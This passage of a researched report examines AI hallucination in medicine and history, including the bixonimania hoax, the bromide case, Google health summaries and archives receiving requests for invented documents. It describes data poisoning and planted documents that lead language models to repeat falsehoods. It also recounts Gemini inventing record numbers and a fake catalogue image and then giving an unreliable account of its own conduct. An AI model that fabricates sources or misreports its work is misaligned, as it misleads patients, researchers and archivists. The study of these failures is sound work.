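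In discussing that result, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way. They cited the May preprint, the fourth of their 13 references. The preprint gave them a ready explanation for a pattern in their own data, which may be why nobody questioned it.

The reference would have passed both of the usual checks. A program that looks for fabricated references would have found a match, because the preprint existed and Banchhor and colleagues gave its web address correctly. A reviewer who compared the claim with the abstract would have found support for it, including the link between bixonimania and blue light, except that the preprint calls for further research and does not mention any in progress. To catch the error, someone had to read enough of the preprint to judge whether it was a real study.

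The retraction notice does not explain how the sentence got through peer review. Cureus says it reviews quality and ethics at several stages of publication, but this reference supported a single sentence in a long discussion and was easy to miss. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools collect their citations and don't read them, according to the aicentral newsletter article *Bixonimania*. That may be what happened here, though there is no public evidence that Banchhor and colleagues used such a tool. They could have made the same mistake by copying the reference from an ordinary search result, and long before chatbots existed, authors were citing papers they had not read.

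Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication, after Nature asked about it. In the retraction notice for Banchhor and colleagues' paper (2026), the editor-in-chief cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and said the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work. The notice does not identify the other two references, but one may be a review of the concept of stress, which the paper cites for a sign of Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder.

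The authors disagreed with the retraction, and their objection has some merit. Their measurements of 250 patients don't depend on bixonimania, and a correction could have removed the sentence. The editor evidently reasoned that authors who had not read one source might have been careless elsewhere. Readers can't tell from the notice whether Cureus found anything wrong with the patient data.

Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' *Bixonimania* on 10 April, three days after the Nature article. Its statement gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then the April preprint had been online for almost two years.

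### How much the experiment proves

Most of the false answers described so far came from models that had no source and invented one. Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000, however, was made up and published by a person, and the chatbot repeated it accurately. The usual remedies for hallucination do little against this kind of error. A model trained to abstain when it lacks information would still answer, because it has found some. Retrieval, which helps prevent invented references, probably supplied the false figure.

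HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a later study that may explain why the jokes in the bixonimania preprints did so little to stop chatbots from treating the disease as real. Researchers gave models false medical claims that were taken from social media, inserted into real hospital discharge notes, or written into simulated cases. The models accepted the claims more readily when the prose sounded clinical and authoritative. Recasting a claim with a logical fallacy usually made the models less likely to accept it or made no difference, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to accept it. The bixonimania preprints are almost entirely in a clinical style, with a few absurd phrases in otherwise ordinary sentences about trial design and image processing.

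The bixonimania experiment had no control, though. The team could have invented a second disease, planted nothing about it and asked the same chatbots the same questions. Any difference between the two sets of answers would have measured the effect of the planted documents. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the answers came from the documents and how many from the models' tendency to elaborate on an unfamiliar word.

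Accounts of the experiment also quote a selection of striking answers without reporting how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots expressed doubt, so readers can't calculate an error rate from them. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the Cureus paper made the chatbots' answers more confident, because they could now find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after November 2024.

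Alber and colleagues also tested planted falsehoods, but their test had a comparison, according to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. They inserted medical misinformation into a model's training text, where it made up 0.001% of the total. Harmful answers to probing questions rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer relying on those tests would have noticed nothing. A filter that compared the model's answers with a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. Unlike the Gothenburg team, Alber and colleagues did not have to publish anything false.

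The more serious objection is that the experiment damaged the research record. On 4 May 2024, three weeks after Copilot and Gemini had described the disease as real, the team submitted the preprint that Cureus later cited. If the only question was whether chatbots would repeat a planted falsehood, the experiment could have stopped before that submission. Both papers stayed up until a journalist exposed them, and three dermatologists who were never asked to take part lost a publication.

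The team could not have announced the hoax in advance without defeating the test, and the second half of the experiment exposed a weakness in people that the first half could not have. Alex Ruani, who studies misinformation at University College London, called the case "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates". Pablo Young, a doctor at the British Hospital in Buenos Aires, told La Nación that an AI that invents things is less of a problem than a system that fails to verify them. Osmanovic Thunström said she wanted to show that people have forgotten to be sceptical of information that comes so easily, according to N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026). She also warned that others could use the same method with worse intentions.

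The story itself was soon distorted. In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. aicentral pointed out that the number was OpenAI's estimate of how much people use ChatGPT for health questions each day, and had nothing to do with the disease. The aicentral article also says that Cureus retracted the paper nearly two years after publishing it, which overstates the delay by more than half a year.

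### Invented details in clinical cases

A team led by Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, measured how often models elaborate on medical fictions when nobody has planted documents about them. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), published in Communications Medicine, they wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians checked the descriptions. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin", a blood test, and the "cardiac spiral sign" as examples of the invented details.

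Omar and colleagues gave the cases to six language models and counted an error whenever a model treated the invented detail as real and built on it. A careful doctor would say that they had never heard of serum neurostatin, one of the invented details. The models made this error in 50% to 82% of cases. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the models did slightly worse on the short ones.

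The team then tried two remedies. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token, made no significant difference, so the errors did not come from unlucky random choices. A brief warning in the prompt that some of the information might be inaccurate reduced the average error rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models overall, it fell from 53% to 23%.

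Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* presents the warning as a practical way to reduce the risk, and it takes almost no effort to add. But even with the warning, GPT-4o elaborated on nearly one in four invented details. Every case in the experiment also contained a fiction, so a model that doubted everything would have scored perfectly. Omar and colleagues therefore could not tell how often the warning would lead a model to reject a real but rare test, which a hospital would need to know before adopting the warning. Sathyanathan and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in one of their models.

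A 2026 review of such experiments, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classifies the study as not mimicking real-world use, because the testers misrepresented the facts on purpose. Doctors don't normally invent blood tests, but they do mishear names, copy errors from old notes and dictate to software that garbles unusual words. A model that accepts "serum neurostatin" might accept those mistakes as well. The error rates show how models respond to a false detail in the notes, but not how often hospital notes contain one.

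All six models are now old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the same month as the second bixonimania preprint, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the leading models of 2026. The study that HealthExec describes is more recent, but it tests false claims and recommendations rather than invented terms. The closest evidence on newer models comes from outside medicine, from Peter Gostev's nonsense questions, on which Claude models have done much better than the others.

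## Medical advice: the bromide poisoning and Google's AI summaries

Bixonimania is not known to have harmed any patient, but a man who had consulted ChatGPT was hospitalized with hallucinations after eating sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases.

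### Three months without salt

The 60-year-old man, who had no history of mental or physical illness, came to the emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He said he took no medicines or supplements, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. But his blood tests were very odd, with a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal maximum of 108, and an anion gap of −21.

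The anion gap is the sodium reading minus the chloride and bicarbonate readings, in the patient's case 141 − 126 − 36, or −21. It is normally a small positive number, because blood also contains negatively charged particles that the calculation leaves out. A strongly negative gap suggests that one of the readings is wrong. The hospital measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide, so his chloride appeared far too high even though he had been avoiding it. The doctors consulted poison specialists, ruled out other causes and diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning. A dedicated test eventually measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

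The patient was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered him. Within a day of admission he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, corrected the salts in his blood and prescribed risperidone, an antipsychotic drug. His psychosis and blood chemistry improved over a three-week stay. He came off risperidone before he went home and was still stable two weeks later.

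Once he was better, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium, not chloride. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online. He also described acne, fatigue, insomnia and slight unsteadiness, all of which fit bromism.

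Early in the twentieth century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide, bromide poisoning may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. Doctors have still reported a few recent cases that didn't involve chatbots, from causes such as dietary supplements and bromide-containing sedatives.

### What nobody can know without the conversation

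Eichenberger and her colleagues never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. From the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. In describing what he read, they note that the swap was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as a food ingredient, but it may equally have answered a general chemistry question without any sign that the man meant to eat the substitute, and it may even have warned him.

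If the question was about chemistry, the answer may have contained no false statement, since bromide does replace chlorine in some cleaning products. The case is therefore weak evidence of hallucination. Before consulting ChatGPT, the man had already decided on his own, mistakenly, that chloride needed replacing. When someone asks a question such as "What can I replace chloride with?", a helpful list of substitutes doesn't correct that mistake.

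When the doctors put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume a medical professional would have asked. A journalist who repeated the test for *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* got a more careful answer, which sorted substitutes by purpose and listed bromide only for cleaning or disinfecting. In October 2026 Sam Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none of them repeated the bromide mistake. He thought the remaining problem was what their answers left out.

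OpenAI said in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

### Google's AI Overviews

The bromide case involved an injury, but there is no record of the chatbot's answer. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of Google that documented AI answers, though it identified no one who had been injured by them. It examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes and the company displays above its search results. People see them without choosing to consult a chatbot, and Google has about 91% of the world's search traffic.

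One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of the right advice. Patients often lose weight, and those who eat too few calories may become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Another summary listed the Pap test, or cervical smear, as a test for vaginal cancer. The test looks for abnormal cells in the cervix, so a woman who trusted the summary could dismiss real symptoms because her last smear was clear.

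The third example was a search for the normal range of liver blood tests. The Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which carries the Guardian's follow-up report, describes the answer as a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to their test. She was more worried that the summary didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Someone reassured by the numbers might skip a follow-up appointment.

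Google removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". It would not comment on individual removals but said it makes broad improvements where summaries "miss some context". A summary still appeared when the Guardian typed "lft reference range", so the removals did not cover every wording of the question.

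Google left the cancer and mental health summaries up, saying they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Linking to reputable sources doesn't answer Hebditch's objection, because a summary can copy every number correctly from a good hospital's website and still mislead a patient whose laboratory uses a different range. The Guardian reported in February, in Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that the warning to seek expert advice appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more", below the additional advice.

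The Guardian's reporters looked for bad answers to health searches and asked specialists to judge them. This is a good way to find dangerous advice, but it can't show how common such advice is because the searches were not a random sample.

### The "basilar ganglia"

Doctors should be better placed than patients to catch such errors. In May 2024, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a group of Google research models trained on medical data. One illustration shows a report that the model wrote from a head CT scan. The report includes an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning an area of tissue killed by a past stroke, which Google presented as a finding that the human radiologist had missed.

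The brain has basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells that help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors and was reviewed by medical professionals, but none of them caught the error. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed it and told Google, which changed the word to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore objected in public, Google restored the original word and added an explanation. The paper still contained the error in August 2025.

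A caption now in the blog post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) explains "basilar" as a "common mis-transcription of 'basal'" that the model learned from its training data, and adds that the meaning of the report is unchanged. This is plausible, because many radiologists dictate their reports, and software or a typist could easily confuse the two words. A radiologist would also probably understand the phrase, since "left" and "ganglia" both point to the basal ganglia and the basilar artery runs up the midline. But Google employees had first called the mistake a typo, which suggests a single slip, while a model that has learned a wrong term from its training text can produce it repeatedly.

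Maulin Shah, the chief medical information officer of Providence, a group of 51 hospitals, told The Verge that the two extra letters were "a big deal". He worried more broadly that staff stop checking text that is usually right. A careful reader might also have queried why the generated report rules out any infarction immediately after describing the old infarct, though a doctor could take that to mean only a recent infarction.

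Yang and colleagues themselves reported much worse errors. A radiologist compared 92 of the model's head and neck CT reports with the originals and judged that only 53% would have led to the right care. Of the reports that failed this test when the original passed, roughly half contained hallucinations, such as cysts or bleeding between the brain and skull that weren't there. A doctor who believed in a non-existent bleed could do far more harm than one who read "basilar" for "basal". Google was not selling Med-Gemini, and Yang and colleagues wrote that its performance was not yet good enough for clinical use.

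*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested whether specialists reject wrong advice. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then again after seeing the answers and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, which means they gave up about 4% of the answers they had got right on their own.

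### The Oxford trial

Patients must decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply, which is harder than judging a finished report. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in Nature Medicine, tested how well people do both.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache during an evening out, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, working separately, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.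 Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares how often a model named at least one relevant condition when given the full text and when a participant described the case to it. The last column shows how often the model chose the right course of action when given the full text.

| Model | Relevant condition, full text | Relevant condition, talking to a participant | Right course of action, full text |
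|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants in all three groups named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. Much of the information was therefore lost when users described the case to the model, and about half of what remained was lost between the model's replies and the users' final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and only 43% of responses overall were right. Command R+ searches the web before it answers, but its users did no better than the others.

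Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model advised someone in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

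Participants had little success telling good suggestions from bad. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants put forward an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than the models' suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

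In a public summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with web searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming a condition, but not for deciding what to do, where using a chatbot made no difference. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's symptoms, without the worry or physical sensations of a real illness.

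The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial came out in February 2026, but the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models date from the first half of that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A chatbot that asked more questions before answering might get users to mention some of the symptoms they left out. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with people, because simulated patients were a poor substitute. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

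### How good the answers are now

Newer models do very well on medical examinations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ChatGPT 5 answered 92% of exam-style questions correctly, Gemini Pro 2.5 89% and Claude 4.1 Opus 86%. When the researchers removed parts of the models' written reasoning, ChatGPT 5's accuracy fell by only two points. A convincing explanation may therefore have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so it is a poor guide for a patient who wants to check that answer. Exam scores are also weak evidence of how well the public will do with a model's help. In Bean and colleagues' trial, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while their users got that scenario right less than 20% of the time.

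There is good evidence that models can match or beat doctors when both work from a written case. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists physician-level clinical reasoning among the models' existing uses. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model working alone solved diagnostic problems better than doctors did, whether or not the doctors had its help.

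The most informative recent measurement is NOHARM, a study led by physicians and computer scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. It uses 100 clinical cases and the judgements of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in the study's latest version, GPT 5.5, the best model, gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst, did so in 24.5%.

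Klaus and MacCarthy overstate this result when they take it to mean that GPT 5.5's health answers could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. The cases came from family doctors who had asked a specialist for help, so they are harder than most questions people put to a chatbot. In the study's first version, from December 2025, the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians on the same kind of case. About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as a test they should have recommended. Illingworth had the same impression of the four chatbots. A patient is unlikely to notice a missing test, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

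*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were rated "highly problematic". NOHARM's 8.9% figure is based on different questions and a different standard, "potential for severe harm", so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

Neither figure counts injured patients. To estimate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many people asked, how many followed the advice and what would have happened to them otherwise. The closest evidence comes from clinics. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. In some of these visits, a model checked the clinicians' decisions as they worked. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment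 errors than those without it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, and trained staff, not patients, read the model's advice.

The only evidence about people using chatbots at home comes from individual cases. In July 2026 CBS News reported, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, on a suit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. The suit's claims are allegations, whereas laboratory tests confirmed the bromide poisoning. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every day, and even a confirmed poisoning doesn't show how often its answers cause harm. Published cases will also miss many injuries. The bromide patient's doctors learned about ChatGPT only because he recovered enough to tell them. Medical journals are even less likely to report on people whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital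 in time.

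## History: archives asked for documents that never existed

When a chatbot invents a historical document, archives often receive requests to see it. Late in 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives in Geneva include records of prisoners of war throughout the twentieth century, published a warning about such requests. According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, chatbots may produce false catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and references to platforms that have never existed. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

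The ICRC doesn't say how many of these requests it has received or how its staff recognised them. It also overstates when it says that chatbots always produce an answer, even when the historical sources don't contain one. Models can decline to answer, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did for most of the questions in AA-Omniscience. The ICRC still gives sound advice, which is to look in its online catalogue or start from a scholarly work that cites its files.

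Sarah Falls runs services for researchers at the Library of Virginia, which is also the state's archive. She told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions cite works or documents that don't exist, so the share of emailed questions that rest on invented sources could be much smaller. But that share would also include emails that people write themselves about invented references a chatbot gave them.

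The library has not explained its estimate, which presumably comes from staff who recognise ChatGPT's style. When someone asked the UK National Archives how many of its freedom of information requests came from AI, it replied that it had no way of knowing. Barry Trott wrote on the Library of Virginia's blog in 2026 that librarians were reporting more and more AI-generated enquiries, but he gave no newer figure.

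### The will of Francis Beaton

Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My 'methodology' was a series of errors* recounts family historian Lyn James's chats with Google's Gemini. She asked it to help her trace Richard Beaton, a Dorset man whose will the Prerogative Court of Canterbury proved in 1590. This Church court dealt with the wills of people who were wealthy or had property in more than one diocese. Gemini told James that the court's indexes also contained wills for Thomas Beaton, from 1639, and Francis Beaton, from 1652. She found Richard's and Thomas's wills in the National Archives' online catalogue, but not Francis's. Richard's will mentioned a son named Francis, so he was a plausible man to look for.

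Gemini then gave her four different reference numbers for Francis's will. One was PROB 11/221/421, which means entry 421 in volume 221 of PROB 11, the series of registers into which the court copied wills. The number is genuine, but it belongs to the will of Lazarus Swett. The other three also led to other men.

James asked Gemini how it had found the record and requested an image of the search result. Gemini produced a picture of a catalogue page with another wrong number, the wrong logo and the word "Arrchives". When she questioned the picture, Gemini replied that it had used an image generator. It later said that it had guessed the reference numbers and added details about the register's pages to make them sound better researched.

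This confession is no more reliable than the original answer, because Gemini was again generating plausible text. It placed Francis in Mudford, although its earlier answers had placed him in Over Compton. It also stated that the volume contained no will for him, after telling James it had no access to the catalogue.

An archivist who received James's question would probably begin as she did, by looking up the number. The National Archives explains on its *Make a records enquiry* page that staff use the same catalogue information as the public, and asks people to check any reference from a chatbot before writing in. That check takes a minute and shows that the number is wrong, but it can't show that Francis left no will. A lesser church court might have proved one, a clerk might have spelt his name differently, or a copy might survive among uncatalogued family papers. An archivist could spend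 days on these possibilities without finding a will or ruling one out.

### Why a journal article is easier to check

Librarians can get much closer to proving that a journal article never existed. On the Library of Virginia's blog, Rebecca Schneider describes one such search from 2023. A researcher requested an article from the 1970s by a noted scholar of American legal history, and the journal, issue and date matched a real publication. Schneider and a colleague checked the journal in print and online, two large databases, printed indexes and the endnotes of the author's books, but found no trace of the article. Schneider then went back to the short web article that cited it and recognised ChatGPT's style. Two of the three works in the web article's bibliography did not exist.

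A real article would have appeared in a particular issue, and many libraries would hold copies. Even so, a librarian quoted by Roth (2026) says she can't definitively prove an article doesn't exist, only that it isn't where she would expect to find it. A match in a scholarly database doesn't prove that an article exists, since some databases now list invented works.

An archival document usually exists in a single copy. It has no universal identifier like the DOI code that publishers assign to journal articles, and often no catalogue entry of its own. Archivists commonly describe a whole box or folder, for example as "correspondence, 1941–1943", without listing the hundreds of letters inside. If a chatbot invents a letter from 1942, its absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it is fake, because most genuine letters are absent too. Someone has to open the box, and even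 if the letter isn't there, it could be misfiled or held in another archive. As Falls told Vergano, "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

Such searches take a lot of work because the collections are so large. The ICRC's *Safeguarding archives* describes millions of files on paper, microfiche and microfilm in different parts of Geneva, with more than 36 million index cards from the Second World War alone. The ICRC had so many requests about prisoners and detainees that it introduced a quota. Readers sometimes can't get documents that do exist, because whole series leave the reading room while a contractor scans them, according to the ICRC's *Digitization of archives*.

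When an archive cannot find a document, it can look as if the archive is hiding it, particularly if its records concern war and detention. The ICRC says in its notice that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, and gives other possible explanations, such as an incomplete citation or a document held elsewhere.

The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification. This is reasonable, but a researcher with a garbled reference to a genuine document may get less help. Some archives have introduced their own AI assistants. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes how they return short answers with references to archival sources. These assistants should invent fewer reference numbers than a general chatbot, but they can't retrieve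 a letter that nobody has described or digitised.

### The Seshat test

In August 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested how much language models know about history without looking anything up. Their paper, *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, used about 36,000 entries from the Seshat Global History Databank, which scholars have been building since 2011. The entries cover some 600 societies, mostly from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution.

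Each question names a society, a period and a characteristic, such as writing. The model must choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers apply where direct evidence is sparse or missing and scholars rely on indirect evidence. The correct answer therefore depends on both what historians believe and what kind of evidence they have.

The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, so a program that always gave that answer would score 47%. Hauser and colleagues therefore calculated the success rate separately for each of the four correct answers and averaged the results. On this measure, called balanced accuracy, always answering "present" scores 25%, the same as random guessing. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 33.6%. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a widely used test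 of high-school world history.

When the team scored only "present" and "absent", the best result was 63.2%, with chance at 50%. Both top scores are a little over a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect result, so distinguishing direct from indirect evidence was not the main difficulty.

The next table shows balanced accuracy for the two best models in selected regions and periods.

| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
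|---|---|---|
| All | 46.0% | 44.7% |
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% |
| 2000–1500 BCE | 47.0% | 48.9% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% |

A lack of training text could explain the low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, but it would also predict the best results for Europe, and both models did better on Latin America. Hauser and colleagues conclude that models handle the limited knowledge of early periods well and struggle with the complexity of later ones. This fits GPT-4 Turbo better than GPT-4o, which scored about the same on the Neolithic questions as on the most recent ones.

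No historians took the test, so nobody knows what an expert would score. Outside experts had not yet reviewed about 22,000 of the entries, although the team expected their review to change fewer than 5% of them. The results still support the summary by Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, in PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*. She said that models were "great for basic facts" but not yet up to doctoral-level historical inquiry.

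### Newer tests of historical knowledge

Some later tests require written answers. *Lost in Historical Time* (2026) uses open questions from the Polish school-leaving examination in history and compares the models with human candidates, which the Seshat test does not do. It cites an earlier test, HiBenchLLM, as confirming that models do worse on material from outside the English-speaking world, including France.

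In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history tests and found that scores fell sharply when the questions were unlikely to have appeared in the training text, when they covered global rather than Western history, and when models had to write answers instead of choosing them. He concluded that historical reasoning was beyond the leading models. Even the Polish test may overstate what models can do, because past papers are public and some of the questions and answers may have been in the training text.

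Historical research demands more than a school examination because historians often have to decide how far incomplete evidence supports an answer, rather than give an accepted one. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) introduced a test with 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for over 1,300 years. Specialists wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question, to check skills such as reasoning from evidence. Even the best of the 18 models tested struggled with complex questions.

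No one appears to have published Seshat results for the leading models of 2026. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* still covers only seven models, and the June 2026 survey *Reasoning4Sciences* found no systematic comparison of dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the difficult questions in AA-Omniscience without search, so newer models would probably do much better than 46%, but their progress on the least documented societies is harder to guess.

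### Invented Holocaust history and deliberate denial

On 18 June 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, warned that AI could distort the history of the Holocaust. Euronews (2024) reported this as a warning about a new surge in Holocaust denial, but much of UNESCO's report, *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), concerns unintended errors.

ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators supposedly carried out campaigns of mass murder in rivers and lakes. Makhortykh says that no such campaigns took place. He traces the invention to "Holocaust by bullets", historians' name for the mass shootings of Jews. Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, invented quotations from witnesses. Some false quotations from chatbots have since appeared in a published book.

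Makhortykh attributes many of these errors to "data voids", subjects on which a system has too little information. Asked about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, a small town in Ukraine, Bard repeated details from Babyn Yar, the much better-known massacre in Kyiv, and so gave a false account of how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part. A reader could easily miss these errors because the details are true of Babyn Yar.

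Chatbots' answers also varied with the language of the question. In an earlier study, Makhortykh and his colleagues put 74 prompts about the Holocaust in Ukraine to chatbots in different languages. Bard declined to answer 1% of the prompts in English but more than 30% in Russian, while ChatGPT made the most factual errors in Ukrainian. The report does not estimate how often chatbot users encounter invented Holocaust history, and its examples come from systems that developers have long since replaced.

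Under the definitions Makhortykh uses, denial is an attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not happen, and distortion is an *intentional* effort to excuse or minimise it. The "Holocaust by drowning" is neither, since no one was trying to deny or minimise anything. But propagandists can get a chatbot to generate denial by evading its safeguards, or use a system that has none. Others have used AI to imitate the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*.

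Readers can't always tell from the text alone which of these has happened. In an app that let users talk to simulated historical figures, the simulated Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. A Holocaust denier could have written the same lie, but a model imitating Goebbels might produce it without the user asking for it. A model can also pick up a false claim from denial websites in its training text and repeat it to someone who asked in good faith.

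Improving chatbots' knowledge of history and their willingness to abstain should lead them to invent fewer massacres, but it won't stop them from writing propaganda on request. Developers need safeguards against that, though safeguards can also block honest questions. *Preserving Historical Truth* tested a related weakness, revisionist history in chatbots' answers, by asking about 500 contested events from 45 countries in 11 ways each. The amount of revisionism varied with the model, the country and the type of prompt.

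Even accidental inventions, such as a made-up witness quotation, can help deniers. Makhortykh warns that once people know AI can fabricate testimony, they may dismiss genuine recordings of survivors as fakes. The report does not measure how many people have come to doubt real evidence.

### Transcription and old ciphers

Archives also use AI to find real documents. Makhortykh writes that the Arolsen Archives in Germany, which hold records of Nazi persecution, have used it to index prisoner and transfer lists. The Art Newspaper's *Unesco warns that AI could rewrite Holocaust history* (2024) reports that Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, uses AI to identify previously unknown victims.

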